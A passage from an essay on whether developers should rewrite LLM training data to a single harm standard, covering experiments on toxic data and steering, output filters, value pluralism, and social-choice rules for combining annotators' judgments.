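The main comparison used only 30 questions, and the researchers belong to a group that wants AI models to have this value. They also didn't test a model that had never seen the compassion texts, so it is unclear how much of the 60.2% those texts produced. 3,000 texts are also very few compared with a fully rewritten dataset, which might affect a model much more.

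Liu and colleagues took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama model on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. A second round of the same kind of fine-tuning, with a roughly even mixture, brought every copy back to agreeing with the two parties equally often. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers, worked less well. An even mixture left the copies close to their original preferences, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced.

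Preferences were also more stable when successive stages of training agreed. The researchers tried several interventions to change the answers of Republican-leaning models. The most effective one, which altered the models' weights, flipped 36% of answers when the first stage of training had left the model neutral, but 20% when that stage had already made it lean Republican. If a company rewrites its training data and later fine-tunes the model under the same harm standard, the model's norms may be harder to change than if the company had taken only one of those steps. However, all of the preferences in the study came from fine-tuning, so the results are only indirect evidence about norms that a model learns throughout pre-training.

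The evidence that pre-training has lasting effects is stronger for abilities. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to filter training data at several thresholds, then fine-tuned each resulting model on the same labelled examples of toxic language. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data were still the worst at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford report that after they filtered medical tokens from the training data, their largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation.

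A dialect may be easier to recover. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that models tend to switch to standard English when they continue a text written in the dialect. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to favour the dialect, annotators judged the adjusted version the better match for the original's dialect 73% of the time. The adjustment didn't measurably reduce the models' general ability. But this method brings out something the model has already learned, so it would probably work less well if a rewriting pipeline had removed the dialect from the training data.

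Contested norms may therefore persist less reliably than abilities. The most informative test would be to apply a contested harm standard throughout pre-training and then try to undo it, which none of these experiments does.

### Keeping toxic text and controlling it later

Some evidence suggests that developers could leave toxic text in the training data and still get a well-behaved model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on C4, a relatively clean web dataset. They held the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, up to 25% of the data. Then they tried to make the models less toxic, either with a prompt asking for respectful text or by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives Perspective API toxicity scores for the models' continuations, on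 a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic but also easier to control. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disrupts those concepts too. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly. The benefit peaked when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data.

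Strong steering worsened the 4chan model's general predictions more than the clean model's, so comparing the two at the same strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic (16.3 against 19.8), and it predicted ordinary text better.

This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding two years earlier that the models best at recognising toxicity were those trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed. It also fits the high attack success rate of the model that Maini and colleagues trained on only the safest text. The three results count against strict filtering, but less against rewriting, which can keep the subject matter of a harmful text.

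Steering can accommodate some disagreement because its strength can vary between deployments. A tenants' forum could use a little and a school could use a lot. But steering only makes a model more or less toxic by one definition. If old people and tenants disagree about what is toxic, each group would need its own steering direction.

Steering is also easy to undo, for better and worse. Anyone who has the model's weights can switch it off. Adversarial prompts succeeded against the 4chan model 82% of the time without steering and 38.5% with strong steering. A developer who releases a model's weights and fears serious misuse has good reason to want something more permanent.

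### Who can see the rule

When a chatbot refuses to repeat the tenant's insult, he knows that some rule has stopped it, and he can complain or try another wording. If a rewriting pipeline had removed such insults from its training data, the chatbot might just suggest "My landlord has been slow to arrange a repair." Neither the tenant nor the people whose forum posts the pipeline had rewritten would have any reason to suspect a rule.

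But output filters can be just as hard to notice. The one that Xu and colleagues tested returned the least toxic of ten continuations without indicating that it had rejected the other nine. A source-level standard can also be quite open. Maini and colleagues propose that every training dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card" showing how its texts score for safety and how often phrases from various categories of harm occur. The tenant couldn't learn from a report card what had happened to his own post, but outsiders could learn far more from it and the published rewrites than from what most companies disclose about their filters.

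What outsiders can see therefore depends largely on what developers choose to publish. Longpre and colleagues point out that even developers who document how they select training data rarely explain why they chose a method or what effect it had.

Even with full disclosure, the effects of a rewriting rule would be harder to measure than those of an output filter. A researcher can test a filter by running the same prompts with and without it, but to test a rewriting rule she has to train a second model without the rule. Few people outside large companies can afford to do that for a sizable model, so a community could read the rule that governs its language and still not know how the rule had changed the model.

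### Separate rules for separate communities

One model can serve many communities with different output filters. The documentation for Perspective API recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, so a retirement home's chatbot could block the remark about the old goat while a tenants' forum allowed it. Operators can also choose between filters with different standards. The guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited often classified the same text differently, and one has a separate label for "controversial" text. A developer who relied only on rewriting the training data would have to prepare two datasets and train two models to give the same two communities different rules.

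A filter runs after the model is trained, so it can only block or choose among things the model is able to write. It can make a permissive model stricter, but it can't make a strict model more permissive. If rewriting has removed a dialect or a style of insult from the training data, no filter setting will bring it back. A standard applied to the training data therefore limits every community that later uses the model, not just the people who use one filtered system. Of the four differences, this one seems to me to depend least on how developers behave.

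In practice, the company that runs a chatbot usually chooses the filter for its users. The categories in Meta's Llama Guard, for example, come from Meta's own usage policy. A single filter on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users imposes one standard on far more people than a rewritten dataset that only a few researchers use. Filters have the advantage that a company could offer users a choice without training another model, but this helps users only if the company does so.

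A community that dislikes the standard used to rewrite training data may also be able to counter it by fine-tuning the model on its own text. This requires access to the model's weights, enough money and a good supply of text that nobody has rewritten. Speakers of a dialect that filters have already removed from most public datasets may well lack such text.

### The norms of unedited text

Defenders of rewriting can point out that leaving training data alone doesn't make it neutral. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from six training datasets by political leaning in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by ratios between 1.66 and about 6.3. The datasets' positions on eight policy issues also correlated strongly with those of the models trained on them (r = 0.88 on average),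 and in most cases the correlation was strong even before fine-tuning.

Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that changing the data would change the models. The classifier was more likely to miss left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Still, it would be surprising if the data had no influence. The objection is sound but incomplete, because a developer who trains on the unaltered web is also choosing a mixture of norms, one that favours whoever writes most online.

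The web's mixture of norms still differs from a single standard. In the pre-training data for OLMo-3, about 36% of the documents with a political leaning leaned right. A model could learn from that minority how conservatives argue. A rewriting rule that treated the usual conservative arguments as harmful could reduce that share to almost nothing.

Smaller changes might matter too. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on uneven mixtures of opinion and asked for direct answers, the answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the mixtures. If pre-training works the same way, a rule that removed only some of a minority's arguments could leave that minority with less influence on the model than its remaining share of the text would suggest.

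## What value pluralism requires

Value pluralists doubt that any one harm standard could be right for everybody. If one were, it would hardly matter that rewriting training data imposes it on everyone who later uses the model. But their doubt doesn't by itself show that developers should leave contested text alone. A developer could accept that candour and respect are both genuine values and still choose respect on everyone's behalf.

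### Several values and no common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin was a pluralist. He thought that liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when nobody has misunderstood either value. He rejected what he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, monists assume that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that some dependable method would find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin rejected all three assumptions. On a pluralist view, the tenant who calls his landlord a stingy old goat serves one genuine value, by candidly warning other tenants, at the expense of another, respect for an old man.

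Berlin also thought that values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The moderate form of this claim rules out any general scale or ranking but allows us to compare values case by case. The radical form rules out comparison altogether, so we can only simply pick one value or the other. Parfit (1991) defended comparison in *Isaiah Berlin*, arguing that two things can be roughly comparable even if neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

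Harm standards still use numbers. Safety Pretraining's rubric puts swearing, religious belief and self-harm on one scale from 0 to 5, and HSPD's λ sets how toxicity is traded off against similarity of meaning. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that most of machine learning is incompatible with the view that values can't be traded off. A moderate pluralist could accept a scale as a working tool, since a number can record a judgment about a particular case. But she would not conclude that a mention of self-harm and a prejudiced remark are equally bad just because both score 3.

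A value pluralist would expect even a justified rewrite to lose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that people can rationally regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly. That regret is hard to explain if they only gave up a smaller amount of the same thing they gained.

Pluralism is a claim about values, and disagreement between annotators doesn't prove it, since people also disagree about arithmetic. Pluralism doesn't require disagreement either, because a single annotator can feel torn between candour and respect.

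Pluralism also differs from relativism, which Berlin said treats moral views like tastes in coffee. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, held that human beings can pursue only a finite number of values and that anyone with enough imagination can understand them all. He could see how misinformed people came to believe in Nazism, but he thought they were badly wrong and that others had to fight them. A relativist would accept each community's harm standard as right for that community, whereas a pluralist can call one mistaken. Yumatle, in *Pluralism*, similarly argues that pluralists don't treat a culture as the final authority. Critics still accuse Berlin of relativism, partly because he never made clear whether values are objective because of human nature or merely because people hold them.

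The American philosopher John Rawls held that free people who reason well will go on believing incompatible religious and moral doctrines. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* quotes his description of this as "the normal result of the exercise of human reason" under free institutions. This claim, called reasonable pluralism, is about people rather than values, so a Catholic who believes in one true moral order can accept it. The case against a single harm standard needs only this weaker claim, so a developer can't answer it just by rejecting value pluralism.

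### Harm, offence and the word "toxic"

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later defined harm as a setback to someone's interests caused by another person's wrongdoing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*. Losing a tennis match is a setback but not a harm in this sense, because the winner did nothing wrong.

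Offence is an unpleasant state of mind such as shock, disgust or revulsion. Feinberg (1985), in *Offense to others*, argued that preventing it is also a relevant reason for a law, although Mill's official position does not allow this. Feinberg did not think that every offence was enough to justify a law. Bestgen, in *The right (not) to be offended (Free Speech II)*, lists considerations that bear on whether it is, including the speaker's motives, the social value of the speech, how many people it offends and how easily they can avoid it.

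The word "toxic" covers both harm and offence. Jigsaw's definition combines rudeness, which mostly concerns offence, with driving people out of a discussion, which is closer to harm because it can set back their interests. A classifier trained on labels based on this definition produces one score for both.

Harm and offence often occur separately. Someone could politely post a landlord's address and the hours when he is home alone, which would put him in danger without offending most readers. Swearing at a broken boiler is rude but injures nobody. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, gave a complaint about a "stupid essay" a score of 99.7%, which suggests that such classifiers are better at detecting offence than harm.

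The difference between harm and offence matters more when changing training data than when filtering a model's output. Hardly anyone reads a training dataset by accident, so people can easily avoid being offended by it. An insult in the data can offend someone later if the model repeats it, but an output filter can sometimes prevent that. Developers have a stronger reason to change data that could lead to harm, such as a text that would teach a model how to poison a water supply.

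Calling a text harmful doesn't settle the matter. *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes on Feinberg, observes that nearly everyone accepts the harm principle, so people who want to ban something tend to argue that it causes harm even when this is unlikely. Philosophers also disagree about what a person's interests are. An insult the landlord never sees does him no direct harm if his interests consist only in pleasure and the absence of pain, but it might if they include dignity.

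### An argument against rewriting to one norm

The argument has four premises:

1. Rewriting training data under one harm standard settles contested questions for everyone who later uses the model.
2. Some of these contests are reasonable disagreements.
3. Settling a reasonable disagreement for other people requires a justification that they could accept.
4. Developers have less final alternatives at a tolerable cost.

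Therefore, developers should not rewrite contested text to a single norm.

Premise 1 is at least partly true, because no output filter can bring back a style or opinion that rewriting has removed from the data. It is unclear, though, how well contested norms survive fine-tuning. Whether Premise 4 is true depends on how well methods such as tagging work.

Premise 4 also connects premise 3 to the conclusion. People often accept a decision that goes against them because somebody had to decide. If a developer had to choose one norm for everyone, the tenant could accept that as a justification for a norm he disliked. He has much less reason to accept the norm if the developer could have left the question open.

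### When a disagreement is reasonable

A split vote among annotators isn't enough to support premise 2, because it could come from carelessness or prejudice. Rawls suggested a better test with his "burdens of judgment", the ordinary obstacles that divide people even when they reason well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six, and several apply to the tenant's sentence. The evidence on whether jokes about old people lead others to treat them worse may be complicated. "Disrespectful" is a vague word. People also weigh candour and courtesy differently, partly because their experiences differ.

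Some disagreements about what is harmful are almost certainly reasonable. For example, an exile from a dictatorship and a survivor of a civil war can disagree in good faith about whether a call to overthrow a government is harmful. But a developer needs to know which disagreements are reasonable, and separating them from the unreasonable ones requires another norm.

Rawls counted people as reasonable if they were willing to propose and keep fair terms of cooperation and accepted the burdens of judgment. Critics such as Jürgen Habermas object that this builds too much morality into the definition. Gerald Gaus required less, asking what people would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own starting points. If a post argues that wives should obey their husbands, a developer who followed Rawls might exclude this view because it denies that women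 are free and equal citizens, while one who followed Gaus might have to treat it as one side of a reasonable disagreement.

This difficulty does not refute Premise 2, since we can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary. But the premise gives developers little guidance near the boundary, where people could reasonably disagree about a rule for leaving reasonable disagreements open.

### Who can demand a justification

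Premise 3 comes from the public reason tradition, whose supporters hold that rules must be justifiable to the people they bind. A common argument for this is that forcing someone to obey for reasons she could not accept fails to respect her, because it treats her merely as a means.

A developer who rewrites training data doesn't force anyone to do anything. People can decline to use the model, and we don't normally expect a newspaper to justify its style guide to everyone whose letters it edits. Rawls applied public reason only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so a private company's training data would probably fall outside it. Others extend it to all coercion, including coercion by private individuals. Gaus applied it to all of social morality, the rules by which people make demands of each other. Even his version fits awkwardly, because rewriting a person's text changes what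 a model learns from it but makes no demand of that person.

The difficulty of avoiding the standard is a better basis for premise 3. If a newspaper cuts someone's letter, the writer can send it to another newspaper. The tenant has fewer options if all the leading models learned from text rewritten under similar standards. He may have none if the public housing office uses one of them to answer his complaints, which also involves the state. A researcher who rewrites 640 sentences for an experiment owes the public much less justification. The need for justification therefore grows as people depend more on a model, which makes premise 3 plausible for the largest developers and weak for many others.

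People whose writing goes into the data may have a separate complaint. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many of them never consented to this use and don't know about it, and that managers and clients often have more say than annotators over which values the labels reflect. The tenant might not mind a program learning from his post but still object to it learning from a version rewritten to make him sound more polite.

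It is also unclear what people "could accept" means. Supporters of public reason don't require actual agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that earlier theorists moved from actual to hypothetical consent to justify uses of power that people opposed. But if "could accept" means what people would accept with all their present prejudices, a racist can veto a rule against racist abuse. If it means what they would accept after correcting their errors, the developer has to decide what counts as an error. Saying that everyone could accept the rule may then amount to saying that the rule is right. The philosopher Joseph Raz suspected that there is no stable position between these two readings. HSPD's instruction to write content that "conforms to human values" is an extreme example of the second problem, because it attributes a standard to humanity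 without consulting anyone.

Critics also argue that premise 3 defeats itself, because not everyone could accept it. Someone who believes that God forbids blasphemy may see no need to justify a ban to blasphemers. One reply is that stating a condition on the use of power isn't itself a use of power. This reply helps a philosopher more than a developer, because a developer's decision to leave blasphemy in the data affects what the believer's chatbot learns.

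Value pluralism gives premise 3 less support than one might expect. Berlin thought that toleration followed from pluralism, and the political theorist William Galston developed a similar argument. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects Galston's inference, which does seem to have a gap. If neither candour nor respect is the higher value, a developer who always chooses respect hasn't chosen the lower one. Berlin filled the gap by adding that making such choices for oneself is essential to being a moral agent. That belief gives a developer a reason to leave choices open. Without it, she can impose a standard and still be a consistent pluralist, though she can't defend the standard by saying that everyone who ranks the values differently is mistaken.

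### The case for one standard

Some harms are not reasonably contested. Berlin thought human beings share core values by which slavery and ritual murder are wrong, and he considered avoiding extreme suffering the first public obligation. A threat to stab a family clearly violates those values. A Muslim and an atheist may condemn it for different reasons, but some philosophers of public reason hold that people don't need to share a reason for a rule as long as each has a sufficient one. The four-premise argument's conclusion covers only contested text, so it doesn't protect such threats and leaves developers free to rewrite much of what HSPD was designed for.

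A defender of one standard can also point out that a model has to do one thing or the other. When a tenant asks for a draft complaint, the chatbot either calls the landlord a goat or doesn't. If the developer doesn't choose, the answer will depend partly on what people happened to write online, a basis nobody has justified to the landlord.

This is a good reason to choose a default for the model's behaviour, but a weaker reason to remove the alternatives from its training data. A lawyer who has read the arguments on both sides still gives a client definite advice, and can argue the other side for another client. However, leaving the alternatives in the data only postpones the choice of a default, and whoever chooses the default will greatly influence users who never change it.

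Pluralism is also a norm. Berlin observed that the idea that variety is good was probably a product of early Romanticism, and that nobody before the eighteenth century could have accepted it. A developer who preserves variety for its own sake therefore encodes an ideal that many people have rejected. Pluralists should admit this, but they can reply that their norm usually burdens dissenters less, because a devout monist's writings stay in the data along with everyone else's. That reply won't satisfy someone who thinks the presence of blasphemy is itself the harm.

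The most serious objection is that premise 3 applies in both directions. Suppose a chatbot learns from thousands of posts like the tenant's and then sneers at an old woman. She never agreed to that, and she too can demand a justification she could accept. If leaving text alone needs as much justification as rewriting it, premise 3 gives no reason to prefer either.

To answer this, the pluralist needs a relevant difference between leaving a text alone and rewriting it. The best candidate is that leaving it alone is easier to reverse. If the insult stays in the data, a developer can later try to suppress it for the old woman's sake, but no filter can restore for the tenant what the model never learned. The argument against a single norm therefore depends heavily on premise 4. If tags and filters protected the old woman badly or cost far too much, she would have the better claim, and rewriting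 the contested text could be justified.

### Tolerance that comes from prejudice

Suppose 100 annotators judge a post that contains a slur against Black people. All ten Black annotators find it degrading. Of the other 90, 30 object and 60 do not. If every judgment counts equally, the developer leaves the post unchanged by 60 votes to 40, even though every annotator from the target group objected.

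Some of the 60 may share the writer's contempt. Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find prejudiced posts less offensive. A developer who keeps their judgments for the sake of pluralism may be preserving prejudice.

Pluralists believe in several genuine values, but this doesn't commit them to giving every opinion a vote. Berlin rejected Nazism partly because it rested on false beliefs, including that some people are subhuman. This suggests testing whether an annotator's judgment rests on a false belief. If an annotator accepts a slur because he thinks Black people deserve it, the developer can discount his judgment because his belief about them is false. That objection doesn't apply to an annotator who accepts the slur because the writer is quoting a historical document. Philosophers of public reason similarly hold that laws against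 discrimination don't become illegitimate just because racists reject them.

Both annotators click the same button, so the label alone doesn't show their reasons. A developer could exclude everyone who scores high on the scale of racist beliefs, but that would impose a political test for a job and discard those annotators' judgments about unrelated texts. The scale also partly measures denial of racial inequality, and someone could be mistaken about the extent of inequality without despising anyone. It would be fairer to ask annotators for their reasons and discount any that depend on contempt. This costs more, and a prejudiced annotator may learn which reasons sound respectable.

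The annotators also have different amounts at stake. In *Taking profound offence seriously*, Cohen-Almagor (2020) is especially concerned with speech that undermines a target group's dignity in circumstances its members can't avoid. The slur attacks the standing of the ten Black annotators, while most of the 60 would lose little if it disappeared. Taking everyone's interests equally seriously can therefore mean giving some judgments more weight, though how much more is a separate question.

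If the only people who tolerate the post do so out of prejudice, the disagreement isn't reasonable and the argument against rewriting doesn't apply. It may still apply to a post in which a Black writer uses the same word affectionately, because Black annotators themselves disagree about such posts. A developer who treated every use of the word the same way would get one of these cases wrong.

### A majority that objects to gay people

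A man writes on a housing forum, "My husband and I are looking for a flat with a working boiler." Suppose the developer hires 100 local annotators and 80 of them find any mention of gay people offensive. If she follows the majority, the rewriting model might replace "husband" with "friend". Edits like this across a whole dataset would remove almost all mentions of gay couples.

The British judge Patrick Devlin defended something close to majority rule on such questions. Writing when most people in Britain disapproved of homosexuality, he argued that a society has a *prima facie* right to legislate against whatever its members consider immoral. He thought the strength of their belief mattered, not its quality. He nevertheless concluded that the law should tolerate gay sex in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some societies, such as apartheid South Africa, don't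 deserve to have their morality preserved.

Attitudes to gay people still vary widely between countries. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared a language model's answers with people's answers to a World Values Survey question about having gay neighbours. The model's answers were closest to those given in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those given in the Netherlands.

The difference between harm and offence only partly helps here. The man's post doesn't set back anyone's interests, so Mill's principle gives no ground for restricting it. Feinberg's considerations support leaving it alone because it is useful, innocently motivated and easy to skip, but they also support restricting it because it offends many people, perhaps intensely. A developer who relied mainly on the number of people offended would rewrite the post.

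A relativist would have trouble objecting, but a pluralist can answer, with Yumatle, that a culture has no final authority over what is right. She can add that the majority isn't the whole culture. Gay people belong to it too, and they couldn't accept a rule that removes them from the record. The majority might reply that they can't accept a model that learns about gay couples. But asking them to tolerate a model that has learned that gay people exist is a much smaller demand than asking gay people to accept being removed from what it learns.

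This reply depends on a belief in individual liberty as well as on pluralism. The political theorist John Gray argued that pluralism undermines liberalism's claim to universal authority, and a pluralist who agreed with him might let the local majority decide. To rule that out, a developer needs another principle, for instance that mentioning a group or its ordinary life is never enough to make a text harmful.

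Such a principle would also protect religious believers. Safety Pretraining's rubric marks down brief mentions of religious belief, which treats believers as the 80 annotators would treat gay couples, though much more mildly. The principle would also catch some exclusions that nobody intended or voted for, such as when the blocklist removed sentences about women more often than sentences about men.

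### Three kinds of pluralism, applied to a corpus

Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose 28% of people think it is wrong to call a landlord an old goat, and someone asks a chatbot about it.

- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents every reasonable answer. (The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for example for safety.
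- A **steerably pluralistic** model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. It could answer as an elderly reader or as an angry tenant.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If asked repeatedly, it would call the remark wrong about 28% of the time.

These definitions concern a model's answers, but a developer can ask similar questions about a corpus, meaning the body of text a model learns from. Take 1,000 posts about landlords, of which 300 mock them, and suppose a pipeline turns 270 of the 300 into neutral complaints:

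| Kind of pluralism | What the corpus would need | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Some text expressing every reasonable view | It passes, because 30 mocking posts remain |
| Steerable | Enough text from each perspective for a model to learn to adopt it | It passes only if 30 posts are enough |
| Distributional | Each view in the same proportion as in a chosen population | It fails if 30% was the right proportion, because the share is now 3% |

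Overton pluralism is the easiest form for a corpus to satisfy, but it guarantees the least. It requires reasonable answers to appear together, whereas in a corpus they are scattered across texts, so a model can learn from both sides of a dispute and then give only one. Later training can help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training even a single small model to present several perspectives. The standard can also exclude a small group's view, however good its reasons are, if a view counts as reasonable only when a significant part of the population holds it. Setting the threshold too low creates false balance, in which poorly supported views appear equal to well supported ones.

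Steerable pluralism requires training data that shows how people argue as well as what they conclude. To write as an angry tenant would, a model needs to learn how angry tenants argue, including insults such as "old goat". *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that in one domain models could match an organisation's decisions about equally well while differing greatly in how closely they followed its decision process. A rewriting pipeline could cause a similar problem by keeping the tenant's conclusion that the landlord is at fault but discarding the tenant's reasons and language. The developer must also decide which perspectives a model should be able to adopt. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that hate speech might be excluded, and they warn that broad categories such as "elderly reader" can produce stereotypes.

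Distributional pluralism is closest to what pre-training already does. The usual objective, cross-entropy, trains a model to produce each continuation about as often as it follows similar text in the data. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' and people's answers to survey questions using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The answers were nearly always closer before alignment training, the later stage that teaches models to follow instructions and human preferences, than after it. The distance between one LLaMA 2 model's answers and those of American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

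Even before alignment training, however, none of the models came closer than 0.33 to any of the three countries tested, while the American and Japanese populations were only 0.26 apart. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a reason not to treat raw web text as a fair sample of anyone's opinions. Someone also has to choose which population the corpus should represent. If a developer chose the one in which 80% of people object to gay couples, a perfectly representative corpus would mostly express that objection. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model repeats common opinions more often, even harmful ones.

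The four-premise argument best supports Overton pluralism, with enough text from each perspective to make steering possible. People with a reasonable view have a strong complaint if a developer removes it from everything a model learns, and a much weaker one if its share falls from 30% to 25%. A fall to 3% would give them a stronger complaint than a fall to 25%, even though the view is still present. If pre-training exaggerates imbalances, as fine-tuning on political opinions did, a model could learn from the remaining posts but rarely write like them.

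## Who may set the standard, and how judgments are combined

Even a developer who wants to be pluralist has to decide which views are reasonable and which texts are harmful enough to rewrite. Someone needs the authority to make these decisions. If several people share that authority, they also need a rule for combining their judgments, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of people.

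### Five candidates

Developers set most harm standards today. Their best argument is that they are responsible for what their models do. A company can hardly blame its annotators if its model explains how to poison a water supply. The main objection is that the people affected didn't choose the developer. Customers can switch to another company's model, but a landlord insulted by a tenant may not be a customer.

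**A majority vote among annotators** is arguably fair because each vote counts equally and nobody has to judge whose views are better. But the voters are whoever accepted the work, and the people a text insults may be too few to win the vote.

**The target group** also has a strong claim to set the standard. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that its members are the people most affected and usually know most about the harms they face. The main objection is that groups rarely have one view, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs showed. Deferring to the target can also be unwise. Some of the comments in Fleisig and colleagues' study targeted racists, and few people would let racists decide whether criticism of them is harmful.

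**A democratic state** has a mandate that no company has. Its laws bind every developer, and voters can replace the people who wrote them. But angry text is often about the government, which could classify criticism of itself as harmful.

**A deliberating public** is a sample of ordinary people who discuss a question before deciding it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. This makes deliberation attractive to anyone who accepts that reasonable people can hold different values. However, somebody has to select the participants and write the questions, and both choices can affect the answer.

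### Two texts and four rules

Suppose 100 annotators, 20 of them old, judge a joke about old people. Of the 20 old annotators, 14 (70%) call the joke harmful, as do 24 of the other 80 (30%), so 38% of all annotators call it harmful.

Another 100 annotators, 20 of them Black, judge a post in which a Black writer uses a reclaimed slur affectionately. Only 2 of the Black annotators (10%) call it harmful, but 56 of the other 80 (70%) do, which makes 58% overall.

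| The developer rewrites a text if | Joke about old people | Reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all annotators call it harmful | Kept | Rewritten |
| More than half of the target group call it harmful | Rewritten | Kept |
| More than half of either group call it harmful | Rewritten | Rewritten |
| At least 80% of all annotators call it harmful | Kept | Kept |

There are only four possible pairs of outcomes for two texts, and each rule produces a different one from the same judgments.

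Majority rule follows the outsiders in both cases, because they have 80 of the 100 votes. The third rule gives each group a veto over keeping a text. It protects old people from the joke, but it also lets outsiders overrule Black annotators about the slur. Safety Pretraining does something similar with classifiers when it keeps the higher of two harm scores. If each group had a veto over *rewriting* instead, the developer would keep both texts, since most outsiders accept the joke and most Black annotators accept the slur.

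A consensus rule favours the default applied when annotators disagree. If the developer kept only texts that 80% of annotators called harmless, she would rewrite both the joke and the slur, because only 62% accept the joke and only 42% accept the slur. Keeping contested text is easier to reverse than rewriting it, but it would expose old people to a joke that most of them find harmful.

The developer could also give members of the target group extra votes. She would keep the slur if each Black annotator's vote counted more than twice as much as an outsider's, and rewrite the joke if each old annotator's vote counted more than four times as much. Jury learning can produce similar effects by changing the mixture of annotators. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that democratic voting rules are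 normally anonymous, meaning that the result doesn't change if two voters swap ballots. Extra votes violate this condition. They leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI, where some evaluators may have more relevant experience than others.

### When few members of the target group have voted

Any rule that relies on the target group's judgments needs enough annotators from that group. If a fifth of the annotator pool is older people and five randomly chosen annotators label each text, about a third of the texts will have no older annotator.

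Fleisig and colleagues built a model to help fill this gap. One part predicts whom a text targets, and another predicts how annotators would rate it, given their demographic traits and their answers to questions about their experiences online. They tested it on the survey in which 17,280 people rated comments from 0 to 4. Its predictions of the target group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model without information about the annotators. When the researchers checked the predicted targets of 100 comments, 58% were exactly right and 81% were at least partly right.

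That is accurate enough to find texts for review, but not to decide what happens to them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the model to flag cases where the target group seems to disagree with the majority, so that people can review them. They warn that predicted opinions are no substitute for recruiting members of the group, and that a prediction can make a group seem to have a single opinion. Recruiting can also be dangerous, because members of a persecuted group may not be safe if they identify themselves to label data.

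### When there are more than two options

A developer can keep, rewrite or delete a text, and votes are harder to combine when there are three options. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its most famous result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a method can turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. Two further conditions seem reasonable:

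- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too.
- The collective ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, satisfies both conditions. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to relax the second condition, which allows many different voting methods.

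These methods can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could describe a dispute over one text:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep | Rewrite | Delete |
| 4 | Keep | Delete | Rewrite |
| 9 | Rewrite | Delete | Keep |
| 4 | Delete | Keep | Rewrite |
| 2 | Delete | Rewrite | Keep |

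The eight annotators who put rewriting last might think that a doctored text misrepresents its author. Three well-known methods produce three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Deleting wins with 25 points, against 24 for rewriting and 20 for keeping.
- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is deleting. Four of its six supporters prefer keeping and two prefer rewriting, so keeping wins by 12 to 11.
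- **Ranked pairs** compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer keeping to rewriting (12 to 11), rewriting to deleting (13 to 10) and deleting to keeping (15 to 8), which is a circle. The method ignores the narrowest of these majorities, so rewriting wins.

All three methods are respectable, so a developer who chose between them after seeing the votes would be choosing the result.

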